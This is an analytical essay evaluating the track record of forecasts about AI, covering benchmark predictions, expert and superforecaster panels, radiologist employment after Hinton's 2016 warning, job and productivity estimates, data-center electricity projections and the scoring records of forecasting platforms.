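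Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a forecast of no change, but they were not more accurate than trend extrapolation. Individual participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks.

### One gold medal, two scoring rules

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had, but how much credit they get for it depends on the scoring rule:

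| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.95 | −3.77 |
| Experts, 8.6% | 0.84 | −2.45 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

Under the Brier rule, both groups' penalties were close to the maximum, and the experts' was only 12% smaller than the superforecasters'. Under the log rule, it was 35% smaller. The two rules use different units, but each gap can be expressed as the difference in penalty between two forecasts of an event that happens. The Brier gap of 0.12 equals the difference between forecasting 50% and 39%, and the log gap of 1.32 equals the difference between 50% and 13%.

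The Brier score depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is about six percentage points, while the log score depends on their ratio. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the event might care a lot whether its chance is 1 in 12 or 1 in 43, and would then find the log score more informative.

The choice of rule matters less over a long series of questions. If no AI system had reached gold level, the superforecasters would have scored better than the experts by 0.007 under the Brier rule or 0.067 under the log rule. At that rate, making up for this one miss would take about 17 similar questions that resolved No under the Brier rule and about 20 under the log rule. The tournament had only four resolved questions on AI capabilities. A similar question, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters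 gave this 1% and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

The 421 respondents to the AI Digest's survey for 2025 made forecasts for a single year, so they had an easier task than the tournament's participants. Epoch AI published the medians and outcomes. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and the last column shows how many of those intervals contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
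|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

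RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, scored on a scale where the starting code gets 0 and human experts get 1. Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld tests ordinary computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard math problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome, originally 66.3%, after publishing its analysis, so the interval figure for that benchmark may be out of date.

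The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been on all five benchmarks and on revenue. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 71.7% while the survey was open. A forecast of no change from that score would have missed by 9 points, and the median missed by 7. On public concern, a forecast of no change would have been much closer than the median.

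The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome among respondents who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Averaging over the two groups gave an almost exact figure. The 24% starting value also came from OpenAI's own test, while the final score came from Epoch AI, which often gets lower results. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.

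The RE-Bench outcome is also somewhat uncertain because it comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI notes that other leading models might have scored higher.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. Based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters wrote, Epoch AI thinks some of them failed to extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores that might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

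Three of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings resolved Yes. The fourth, on persuasion, did not resolve because OpenAI had deleted that category. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Respondents had doubted that AI models would give much help to people with only basic training who wanted to create such weapons. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. This is weak evidence about accuracy because it rests on three questions, all decided by one company.

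The largest miss in dollars was on revenue, and the survey's outdated starting value may have contributed. The survey gave $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the companies' total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated value. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which would have closed 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. Epoch AI judges the forecasters more harshly because many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the updated figure. Actual revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with revenue for the whole year, but only two of the 33 written explanations clearly did so.

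The median forecast for public concern was more than three times the outcome. Some respondents had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the figure up sharply. Epoch AI suspects others just picked a round number like 1% or 2%.

### Who answered the survey

The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported professional or academic experience with AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The choice of questions was also slanted, since about half concerned skills that would help AI systems do AI research, which is central to the *AI 2027* scenario.

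The results therefore show how well people who expected rapid progress could forecast a year of it, but not how well AI researchers in general would have done. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). This suggests that expecting rapid progress wasn't what made the forecasts accurate, though the evidence is limited because most of the later dates were still in the 2030s.

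Only 111 to 149 people, an even narrower group, gave valid intervals for each question. On average, 77% of these intervals contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. This is encouraging, but the average covers only seven outcomes, and one surprising outcome can fall outside most respondents' intervals.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, names framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (staying too close to a number one has just seen) as weaknesses of expert surveys. The AI Digest survey shows signs of selection bias in its respondents and possibly of anchoring in its revenue forecasts. The review suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly can help separate real changes of mind from noise.

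### A standing panel of experts

FRI has run such a panel, known as LEAP, since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For quantities, each person gives a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, so FRI will be able to score the answers with the rules used for epidemic forecasts.

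Few of the questions have reached their resolution dates, since many are about 2030 or 2040. FRI does not appear to have published an accuracy report for LEAP. But some forecasts for the end of 2026 can already be compared with events.

The clearest miss is on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for 2026 was at least 19 percentage points too low.

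The jump looks less dramatic in light of a reader's comment on FRI's post. The problem set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means five correct answers, and the forecast of 14% meant about two. The four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, compared with GPT-5.2's five. The median expert was still wrong, but a difference of three problems between forecast and result is thin evidence about how fast AI is improving at programming.

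In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, respondents predicted the longest time horizon METR would report at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

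That result exceeded the public's forecast and accounted for most of the growth the experts had expected, with more than seven months of the year left. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 31 implies a doubling about every seven months. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours. The final figure may still be hard to settle because METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Hurtling through 2026* similarly reports that a mid-January forecast of the 50% horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

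Superforecasters on the panel have become less cautious since 2022. Their median forecast is that AI will reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Between the first survey and the one in spring 2026, they also raised their estimates of the impact AI will have by 2040 more than the experts did.

Another LEAP question asked when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares their forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 on questions generated from public data. One system has since ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

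Whether this counts as beating superforecasters is disputed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the human scores come from one exercise in 2024 and that AI systems now answer different questions. With several systems tested every two weeks, one could also pass the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection about different questions is sound because adjusting for difficulty can reduce that problem without removing it.

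A LEAP forecast about general progress has a different flaw. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the experts were asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". In 2030, FRI can therefore score the answers only as forecasts of the panel's vote, not as probabilities of rapid progress.

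### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

FRI says that forecasters underestimated progress both in its tournament and on LiveCodeBench. At first sight, the group forecasts of capabilities above support this, with twelve underestimates and two overestimates. Hypermind's first round was too low on three benchmarks and too high on one, and the AI Digest survey was too low on four and too high on one. The tournament was too low on all four AI questions, and LEAP was too low on LiveCodeBench Pro.

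The count overstates the pattern. Two of the twelve, RE-Bench and FrontierMath in the 2025 survey, were almost correct. MATH and MMLU each appear twice, in overlapping contests, so the same jump in language model capabilities made several forecasts fail.

Underestimates also become visible before overestimates, because the best score on a fixed benchmark can only go up. A score in January can show that a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 was too low, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. Any early look at a forecasting record will therefore find that underestimates make up a larger share of errors than they do in the final tally. This affects LEAP in particular, since its 2026 questions were still open when FRI commented on them.

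Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 2022, they expected too much improvement in the robustness of image recognition, which matters for safety. In 2025, they expected higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved, partly because AI companies were working hard to raise them. Steinhardt slightly overestimated MATH scores in 2023, a year after nearly everyone had underestimated them. The Epoch AI writer who analyzed the 2025 survey had expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, but they reached 40.7%. He thinks he reacted too strongly to o3's sudden success.

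Most of the questions about AI progress in an older Metaculus tournament came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed the results and found that the forecasts had only narrowly beaten chance. The reviewer saw no clear pattern behind the biggest misses.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress when a benchmark's best score was still low and a new method was about to raise it, as with MATH in 2022 and LiveCodeBench Pro in 2025. After the score jumped, some corrected their forecasts and a few predicted too much progress. Raising every forecast by a fixed amount would have improved the 2025 forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified.

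## How have forecasts of AI's effects on work and the economy fared?

Forecasts of benchmark scores depend on how well AI systems will do on a test, while forecasts about jobs and growth also depend on whether employers buy the systems, whether regulators allow them and what else happens to the economy. The best-known jobs and growth forecasts come from interviews, conference talks and economists' papers. They are less specific than the AI Digest survey's question about AI companies' revenue, which had a deadline and a number to check. None of the jobs and growth forecasts below gives a probability for its main claim, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

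### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. A trainee radiologist's 2024 essay in The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years (by 2021), though he added that it might take ten (by 2026).

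Imaging Technology News (2024) gives the number of US radiologists enrolled with Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. *Gender and Racial Disparities in Diagnostic Radiology Residency Programs* (Bitar, Zamzam and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of doctors training in diagnostic radiology. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, publishes the results of the annual match that assigns new doctors to training programs.

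| US count | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists enrolled with Medicare | 30,723 (2014) | 36,024 (2023) | +17% |
| Diagnostic radiology trainees, all years of training | 4,769 (2016–17) | 4,614 (2022–23) | −3% |
| New diagnostic trainees, two main entry routes | 1,128 (2022) | 1,214 (2026) | +8% |

Other counts of radiologists differ, but all show that the workforce grew. *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* gives 37,482 for 2023. An economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the workforce grew by about 10% over ten years.

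A change in how trainees are counted, rather than Hinton's advice, could explain all of the small fall in their number. Interventional radiologists, who use scans to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery, first had their own match in 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound*. Some doctors who would once have counted as diagnostic trainees are now counted separately. The 2022 match alone placed 168 people in the new programs, more than the whole fall of 155. Trainee numbers are also a poor guide to how many radiologists hospitals want, because a 1997 law caps the number of training places that Medicare and Medicaid fund, as *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* explains. In 2026, diagnostic and interventional programs together offered 1,478 places, 5% more than the year before, although Radiology Business' *Match Day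 2026* (2026) reports that fewer people applied.

Whether Hinton's forecast failed depends on which part is graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks it "Missed" because the number of radiologists rose. But the sentence it quotes is about how well AI would perform. The Ledger supplied its own rule, that AI should have displaced radiologists by about 2021, which leaves out Hinton's alternative of ten years. Gans, an economist who was present when Hinton made the forecast, distinguishes the prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much that Hinton had no expertise in. Hinton has since said that he was speaking only of image analysis.

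Even for image analysis, people disagree about whether Hinton's forecast came true. Knowable Magazine says that he was right and that software now matches or exceeds physicians' performance. Gans, citing an article by Deena Mousa, notes that most of these systems look for a single condition in a single type of image. A program may beat radiologists at finding lung nodules in a chest scan but be unable to assess the rest of the scan. Hinton didn't specify a test, so there is no agreed way to settle the question. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which suggests he thought his original five-year forecast had failed.

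The advice has held up less well than the prediction. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools had made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Diagnosis also takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. A forecaster could therefore have been right about how well software would read images and still have been wrong about employment.

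### Why the 47% figure has no score

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47% of US employment was "at risk" of computerization. For a sample of occupations, Frey and Osborne judged whether machines could do the whole job. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations, giving each a probability of computerization. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations where that probability was high.

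People usually read the estimate as covering the next 10 to 20 years, which would put the deadline between 2023 and 2033. Even with a firm date, it couldn't be scored, because "at risk" describes what machines could do. An employer may keep a worker whom a machine could replace because the machine costs more, so high employment in 2033 wouldn't contradict the estimate. The probabilities for individual occupations also refer to an unclear outcome. If software takes over half of an accountant's tasks, readers may disagree about whether the job has been computerized.

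Researchers can test the ranking. If it was informative, employment in the high-risk occupations should have done worse than in the others. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, compared the risk scores with changes in employment from 2013 to 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 in the expected direction. The scores therefore accounted for about 7% of the variation between occupations (0.26 squared). ITIF also points out that employment of insurance underwriters, whom it lists as the most at risk, grew by 16.4%, while that of recreational therapists, the least at risk, fell by 8.9%. The correlation is better evidence than these two examples because it uses the other occupations too.

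For changes in US employment between 2013 and 2018, the ranking added nothing to an older, simpler method that classifies jobs by how routine their tasks are. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that counts jobs, uses an occupation's own past as another baseline. It compares the growth of occupations that feature in discussions of automation with their growth over 1999–2009. Without that comparison, a forecaster could take credit for the decline of an occupation that was already shrinking.

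### Entry-level office jobs

*Behind the Curtain* (Axios, May 28, 2025) reported a warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. "Could" does not specify a probability, and the wording is Axios's summary of an interview, so it may be less exact than what Amodei said.

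The unemployment figure would be easy to check, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a rate every month. The jobs figure needs a definition first. One could check whether the share of Americans aged 22 to 25 who work in professional and office occupations, as measured by the government's household survey, falls by half between May 2025 and May 2030. This measure would miss older people in their first office job and include some young people who are past entry level, but anyone could compute it.

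Neither number would show that AI was responsible. US unemployment passed 14% in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and a similar shock before 2030 would bring unemployment to Amodei's figure without supporting his argument. A forecasting question that specifies AI as the cause therefore needs either a panel of judges or a statistical test that both sides accept in advance.

The evidence so far is mixed. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. His claim is compatible with Amodei's warnings, because McCrory was describing the past and Amodei's forecast window has almost four years left, though Fortune (2026) describes a sharp tension between the two. Anthropic has an interest in calming fears about its products, but McCrory's essay is poorly suited to that purpose because it invites comparison with the chief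 executive's warnings.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, however, report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. As the title suggests, this can be true while the national figures barely move. If the group would otherwise have numbered two million, a 19% shortfall would be 380,000 people, or about 0.2% of a US labor force of roughly 170 million, even if none of them found other work.

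The 19% is a gap between groups, so part of it could come from growth among the peers. It may also have causes other than AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI. Comparing young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same company helps account for a general hiring freeze, which affects both groups, but not for a freeze on hiring programmers alone. A gap that opened first at the companies that adopted AI first would be stronger evidence that AI was a cause.

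Employers' explanations for layoffs are less useful. Snap and Block have both cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of people, but investors may prefer that reason to weak sales or earlier overhiring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. If this view replaces his 2025 forecast, a record of his predictions should show both with their dates.

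### Two estimates of growth

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI cuts costs by 14% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, for example, productivity rises by 0.7%. He thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early studies of AI at work looked at tasks that are easy to learn.

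Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, stresses that that version's estimate of 0.71% was for the whole decade, or about 0.07% a year.

Goldman Sachs made a much larger estimate in 2023. It said AI could raise annual US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points over the ten years "following widespread business adoption" (quoted in Cunningham, 2025). Over a decade, that would raise output per hour by roughly 15%. Labor productivity also rises when companies buy more equipment, so it is fairer to compare this with Acemoglu's estimate for GDP, which includes the effect of extra investment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts that estimate at 1.1–1.6% over ten years, about a tenth of the Goldman figure.

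Goldman's economists agree with Acemoglu that automating many tasks may not be profitable within ten years. They forecast larger gains than he does because they expect displaced workers to move to other productive work and AI to create new tasks. Acemoglu doubts that anyone yet knows where the new tasks will come from.

US labor productivity is the obvious measure for telling the estimates apart. It has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so Goldman's effect would raise growth to almost 3.5%, while Acemoglu's would leave it just above 2%. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.47 points. Goldman's effect is three times that and would probably be visible. Acemoglu's is at most about 0.15 points a year, a third of the standard error, and would need 400 years of data to reach two standard errors.

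Ten years of ordinary growth after widespread adoption would therefore be strong evidence against Goldman's estimate, but it wouldn't let us distinguish Acemoglu's from no effect. Nor would it let us distinguish his from the estimate in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Fast growth would be harder to interpret, since US productivity also sped up in the late 1990s for reasons unrelated to today's AI. For small effects, it makes more sense to check how many tasks companies use AI for and how much they save on each, which are the two numbers Acemoglu multiplies.

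The Goldman estimate also needs a start date. A question writer could date widespread adoption from the first year in which half of US companies report using AI in a named government survey. Goldman Sachs has also forecast that AI will begin to have a measurable effect on US GDP in 2027 and will add 0.4 points to growth by 2034. This forecast has firmer dates, but "measurable" still needs a definition.

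### Electricity for data centers

Forecasts of electricity use by data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, are easier to score. Researchers estimate this use regularly, and they can check a forecast of the total without knowing what caused the demand.

IEA 4E's *Data Centre Energy Use Critical Review of Models and Results* (2025) describes two earlier alarms, one from around 2000 about personal computers and one from the late 2010s about a "tsunami of data". Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory made a more careful projection in 2016, quoted on a web page called *Primary documents*. For comparison, Mytton's *Data center energy and AI in 2025* lists later estimates of actual use, and Koomey's *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (2026) gives a figure for all computing.

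| Projection | What it predicted | Later estimate of actual use |
|---|---|---|
| US coal industry, 1999 | Information technology will need half of US electricity by 2020 | US data centers: 76 TWh in 2018, roughly 2% |
| "Tsunami of data", late 2010s | Data could consume a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025 | All computing: about 6% in 2024 |
| Berkeley Lab, 2016 | US data centers will use about 73 TWh in 2020 | 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023 |

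A terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours. The definitions in each row don't match exactly, but the first two misses are too large for that to explain them. The Berkeley projection was close for the 2010s. It showed little growth for the rest of that decade, and anyone who had extended that trend to 2023 would have been wrong by more than half.

Extending the trend would also have failed, but for the period from 2010 to 2018. Data centers' electricity use rose by 24% between 2005 and 2009, according to the World Resources Institute. At that pace, worldwide use would have grown from 193 TWh in 2010 to almost 300 TWh in 2018. The estimate for 2018 is 205 TWh, because more efficient equipment offset most of the growth in computing. A forecast of no change would have been off by only 6%. In the United States, a forecast of no change from 2018 to 2023 would have been far too low, because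 use more than doubled.

Even here the outcome took time to become clear. One estimate of worldwide data center energy use is 350–500 TWh for 2021, while another is 240–340 TWh for 2022. A forecast of 345 TWh for either year could have looked too low against the first estimate and too high against the second. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, finds that estimates of past use now broadly agree, though projections still vary widely. How much of the total is due to AI is a separate question, which again raises the problem of attribution.

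Errors in demand forecasts can be expensive. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes a public power system in Washington State that planned five nuclear plants to meet growth in demand that never came. It completed one, and some customers in the region still pay for the others through their monthly bills.

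### Warnings that change the outcome

Hinton's advice may have discouraged some people from choosing radiology. The essayist in The New Republic knows a few who chose other careers because of such predictions. *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* surveyed 101 medical students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had at some point considered radiology, 11 had dropped the idea because of AI. In a larger survey, *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, about 10% of 281 students said AI would change their choice of specialty and another 34% said it might.

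These surveys record intentions, and US training programs did not run short of recruits. The share of diagnostic programs that filled all their first-year places rose from 93.4% in 2016 to 100% in 2018, so other applicants must have replaced anyone the forecast deterred. One radiologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she still worries that talk of AI could make the shortage worse.

If many students had avoided radiology, the number of radiologists would eventually have fallen. That would have counted in Hinton's favor under the AI Forecast Ledger's rule, which is based on demand and headcount, even if no hospital had used AI to read a scan. His prediction about performance is much less open to this problem, because how well a program reads images doesn't depend on how many students choose radiology.

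Amodei's warning could help prevent the job losses he forecast. He hoped to jar governments and other AI companies into preparing, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025). If they act and the jobs survive, the forecast will be wrong, but the warning may have been worthwhile. The jobs would also survive if AI had never threatened them, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning. Epidemic forecasters have the same difficulty when people respond to a forecast by staying at home, but they get a new wave to forecast within months.

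A forecaster who expects people to act on a forecast can give two probabilities instead of one, such as "If Congress passes no law to protect entry-level jobs by the end of 2027, there is a 30% chance that their number will halve by May 2030; if it does, there is a 15% chance." After 2027, the platform cancels whichever forecast didn't apply and later scores the other. This prevents the forecaster from blaming a miss on the law. The method does not measure the law's effect, because Congress is more likely to act if the jobs are already disappearing.

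## Do forecasting platforms publish comparable records?

Most well-known forecasts of jobs and growth lack probabilities and clear rules. Forecasting platforms ask for both, so their records should be easier to check. But the platforms publish different kinds of forecast, and outsiders have to check each record differently.

| Platform | What it publishes as its forecast | Where an outsider can start checking |
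|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A median of users' forecasts; in 2023 also a figure weighted by past accuracy | Its question pages, track-record page and data download service; ForecastBench |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | A combined forecast from its users | ForecastBench |
| Manifold | A price in play money | ForecastBench |
| Polymarket | A price in real money | ForecastBench |
| Kalshi | A price in real money | Its own price history |
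| Good Judgment | A combined forecast from superforecasters | One round of superforecaster forecasts from 2024 in ForecastBench |

Every two weeks, ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) comparison of AI systems with people, takes 250 questions from the four platforms shown and saves each platform's own forecast. Anyone can use its public files to score those forecasts without relying on the platforms' calculations. For these questions, the files therefore meet the record criteria on dates, probabilities and outside grading, but they don't meet the completeness criterion because they cover only a sample of the platforms' questions.

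The other criteria need separate checks. Manifold's users write their own markets, so not every market names its resolution source. A price history doesn't include a baseline, so anyone scoring it has to add one. They also have to decide which questions count as being about AI. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so a complete record would have to include the ones it made for clients.

### Metaculus on AI

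Metaculus comes closest to meeting all six criteria. It keeps its questions online with their rules and forecast histories, and has a category for AI. It also records when it resolved or annulled each question, which can be later than the event itself, as Bright Line Watch points out in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions in a tournament in early 2026, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

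In May 2023 Metaculus analyzed all the AI questions it had resolved, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 asking for a number or a date. Lower scores are better:

| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, numbers and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction (weighted by past accuracy) | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The baseline assigns 50% to every yes-or-no question and spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range of every other question. Against this baseline, the community's skill score is 17% on yes-or-no questions and 44% on the rest.

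Both baselines are easy to beat. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' main AI category had resolved Yes, and a forecaster who gave that probability every time would have scored 0.232. Measured against that forecaster, the community's skill falls to about 11%, although nobody could have known the exact rate beforehand. The even-spread baseline scores worse when a question writer allows a very wide range, so some of the 44% may reflect how people wrote the questions. Metaculus rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1, so on a question that allowed dates across a century, a CRPS of 0.096 is as bad as naming a single date and missing by nearly ten years.

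Metaculus published the analysis partly to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were "near chance". That claim relied on a score of 0.237 for a smaller set of AI questions. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on questions whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. It also simulated the 64 questions assuming the community was perfectly calibrated, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. A score of 0.207 is therefore compatible with good forecasting of hard questions, though with so few questions it is also compatible with noticeably miscalibrated forecasting.

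Metaculus calculated its own scores, but outsiders can repeat much of the work. When a reader asked for the data, Metaculus pointed them to its download service and offered to send the code. An outside recalculation for the main AI category in March 2023 gave a score of 0.230, close to the 0.237 on Metaculus' page.

Besides what AI systems can do, the questions covered topics such as company funding, new laws and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warns that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an earlier review of 259 questions, found weak evidence that the community had expected more AI progress than occurred. The benchmark contests of 2021 and 2022 showed the opposite pattern.

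In 2026 Metaculus reported its community's record on a different scale, giving the community median an average peer score of 14.8. A peer score compares a forecaster's log score with those of everyone else on the same question and multiplies the difference by 100. On yes-or-no questions, 14.8 means the median typically gave the actual outcome about 16% more probability than the other forecasters did (for example, 58% instead of 50%). The figure covers all topics and can't be converted into a Brier score, so we can't use it to tell whether the AI forecasts have improved since 2023.

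### When the forecast is read

A question that stays open for a year has many forecasts, and its score depends on which of them count. In 2023 Metaculus' track-record page gave these average Brier scores:

| Forecast read | All topics: questions | Community | Weighted | AI: questions | Community | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 0.087 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
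| 1 month before | 1,463 | 0.112 | 0.106 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months before | 777 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year before | 334 | 0.145 | 0.111 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years before | 57 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| 5 years before | 8 | 0.278 | 0.182 | none | – | – |

A year before resolution, the community's AI forecasts were slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. They were clearly better than that by resolution, when the answer was often almost known.

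By default, the page showed scores at resolution. Across all topics, the community's Brier score was 0.092 at resolution and 0.126 when averaged over each question's lifetime.

The rows of the table also contain different questions, because a question that was open for two months can't appear in the one-year row. Questions that stay open longer resolve Yes somewhat less often, which makes them easier. This may be why the community scored better three years ahead than one year ahead. Measuring the effect of timing alone requires following the same questions back from resolution. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* instead plots up to 101 community forecasts per question, along with the score a perfectly calibrated crowd would expect. The expected score helps separate bad forecasting from hard questions, though forecasts for the same question tend to be right or wrong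 together.

Only 57 of the 1,710 questions had a forecast from three years earlier, and only one of those was about AI. On that question, the community gave the actual outcome a probability of about 46%, and the weighted forecast gave it about 92%. One question is too few to judge how well either method works three years ahead.

### Medians, weights and prices

If five people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the median is 30%. Metaculus' community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

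If the person who said 10% has by far the best record, a platform might give that forecast a weight of 60% and each of the others a weight of 10%. The average is then 26%. The Metaculus Prediction also "extremised" its result, which means moving it further from 50%. The usual argument is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so their average is too cautious. A moderate adjustment would turn 26% into about 17%.

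A market price depends on how much money each trader has. If the person who said 90% has 60% of the money and the other four have 10% each, the price could settle at 66%, which is the average of their beliefs weighted by money. This happens if all five bet in the way that makes their money grow fastest in the long run. The same five opinions have now produced forecasts of 17%, 30% and 66%.

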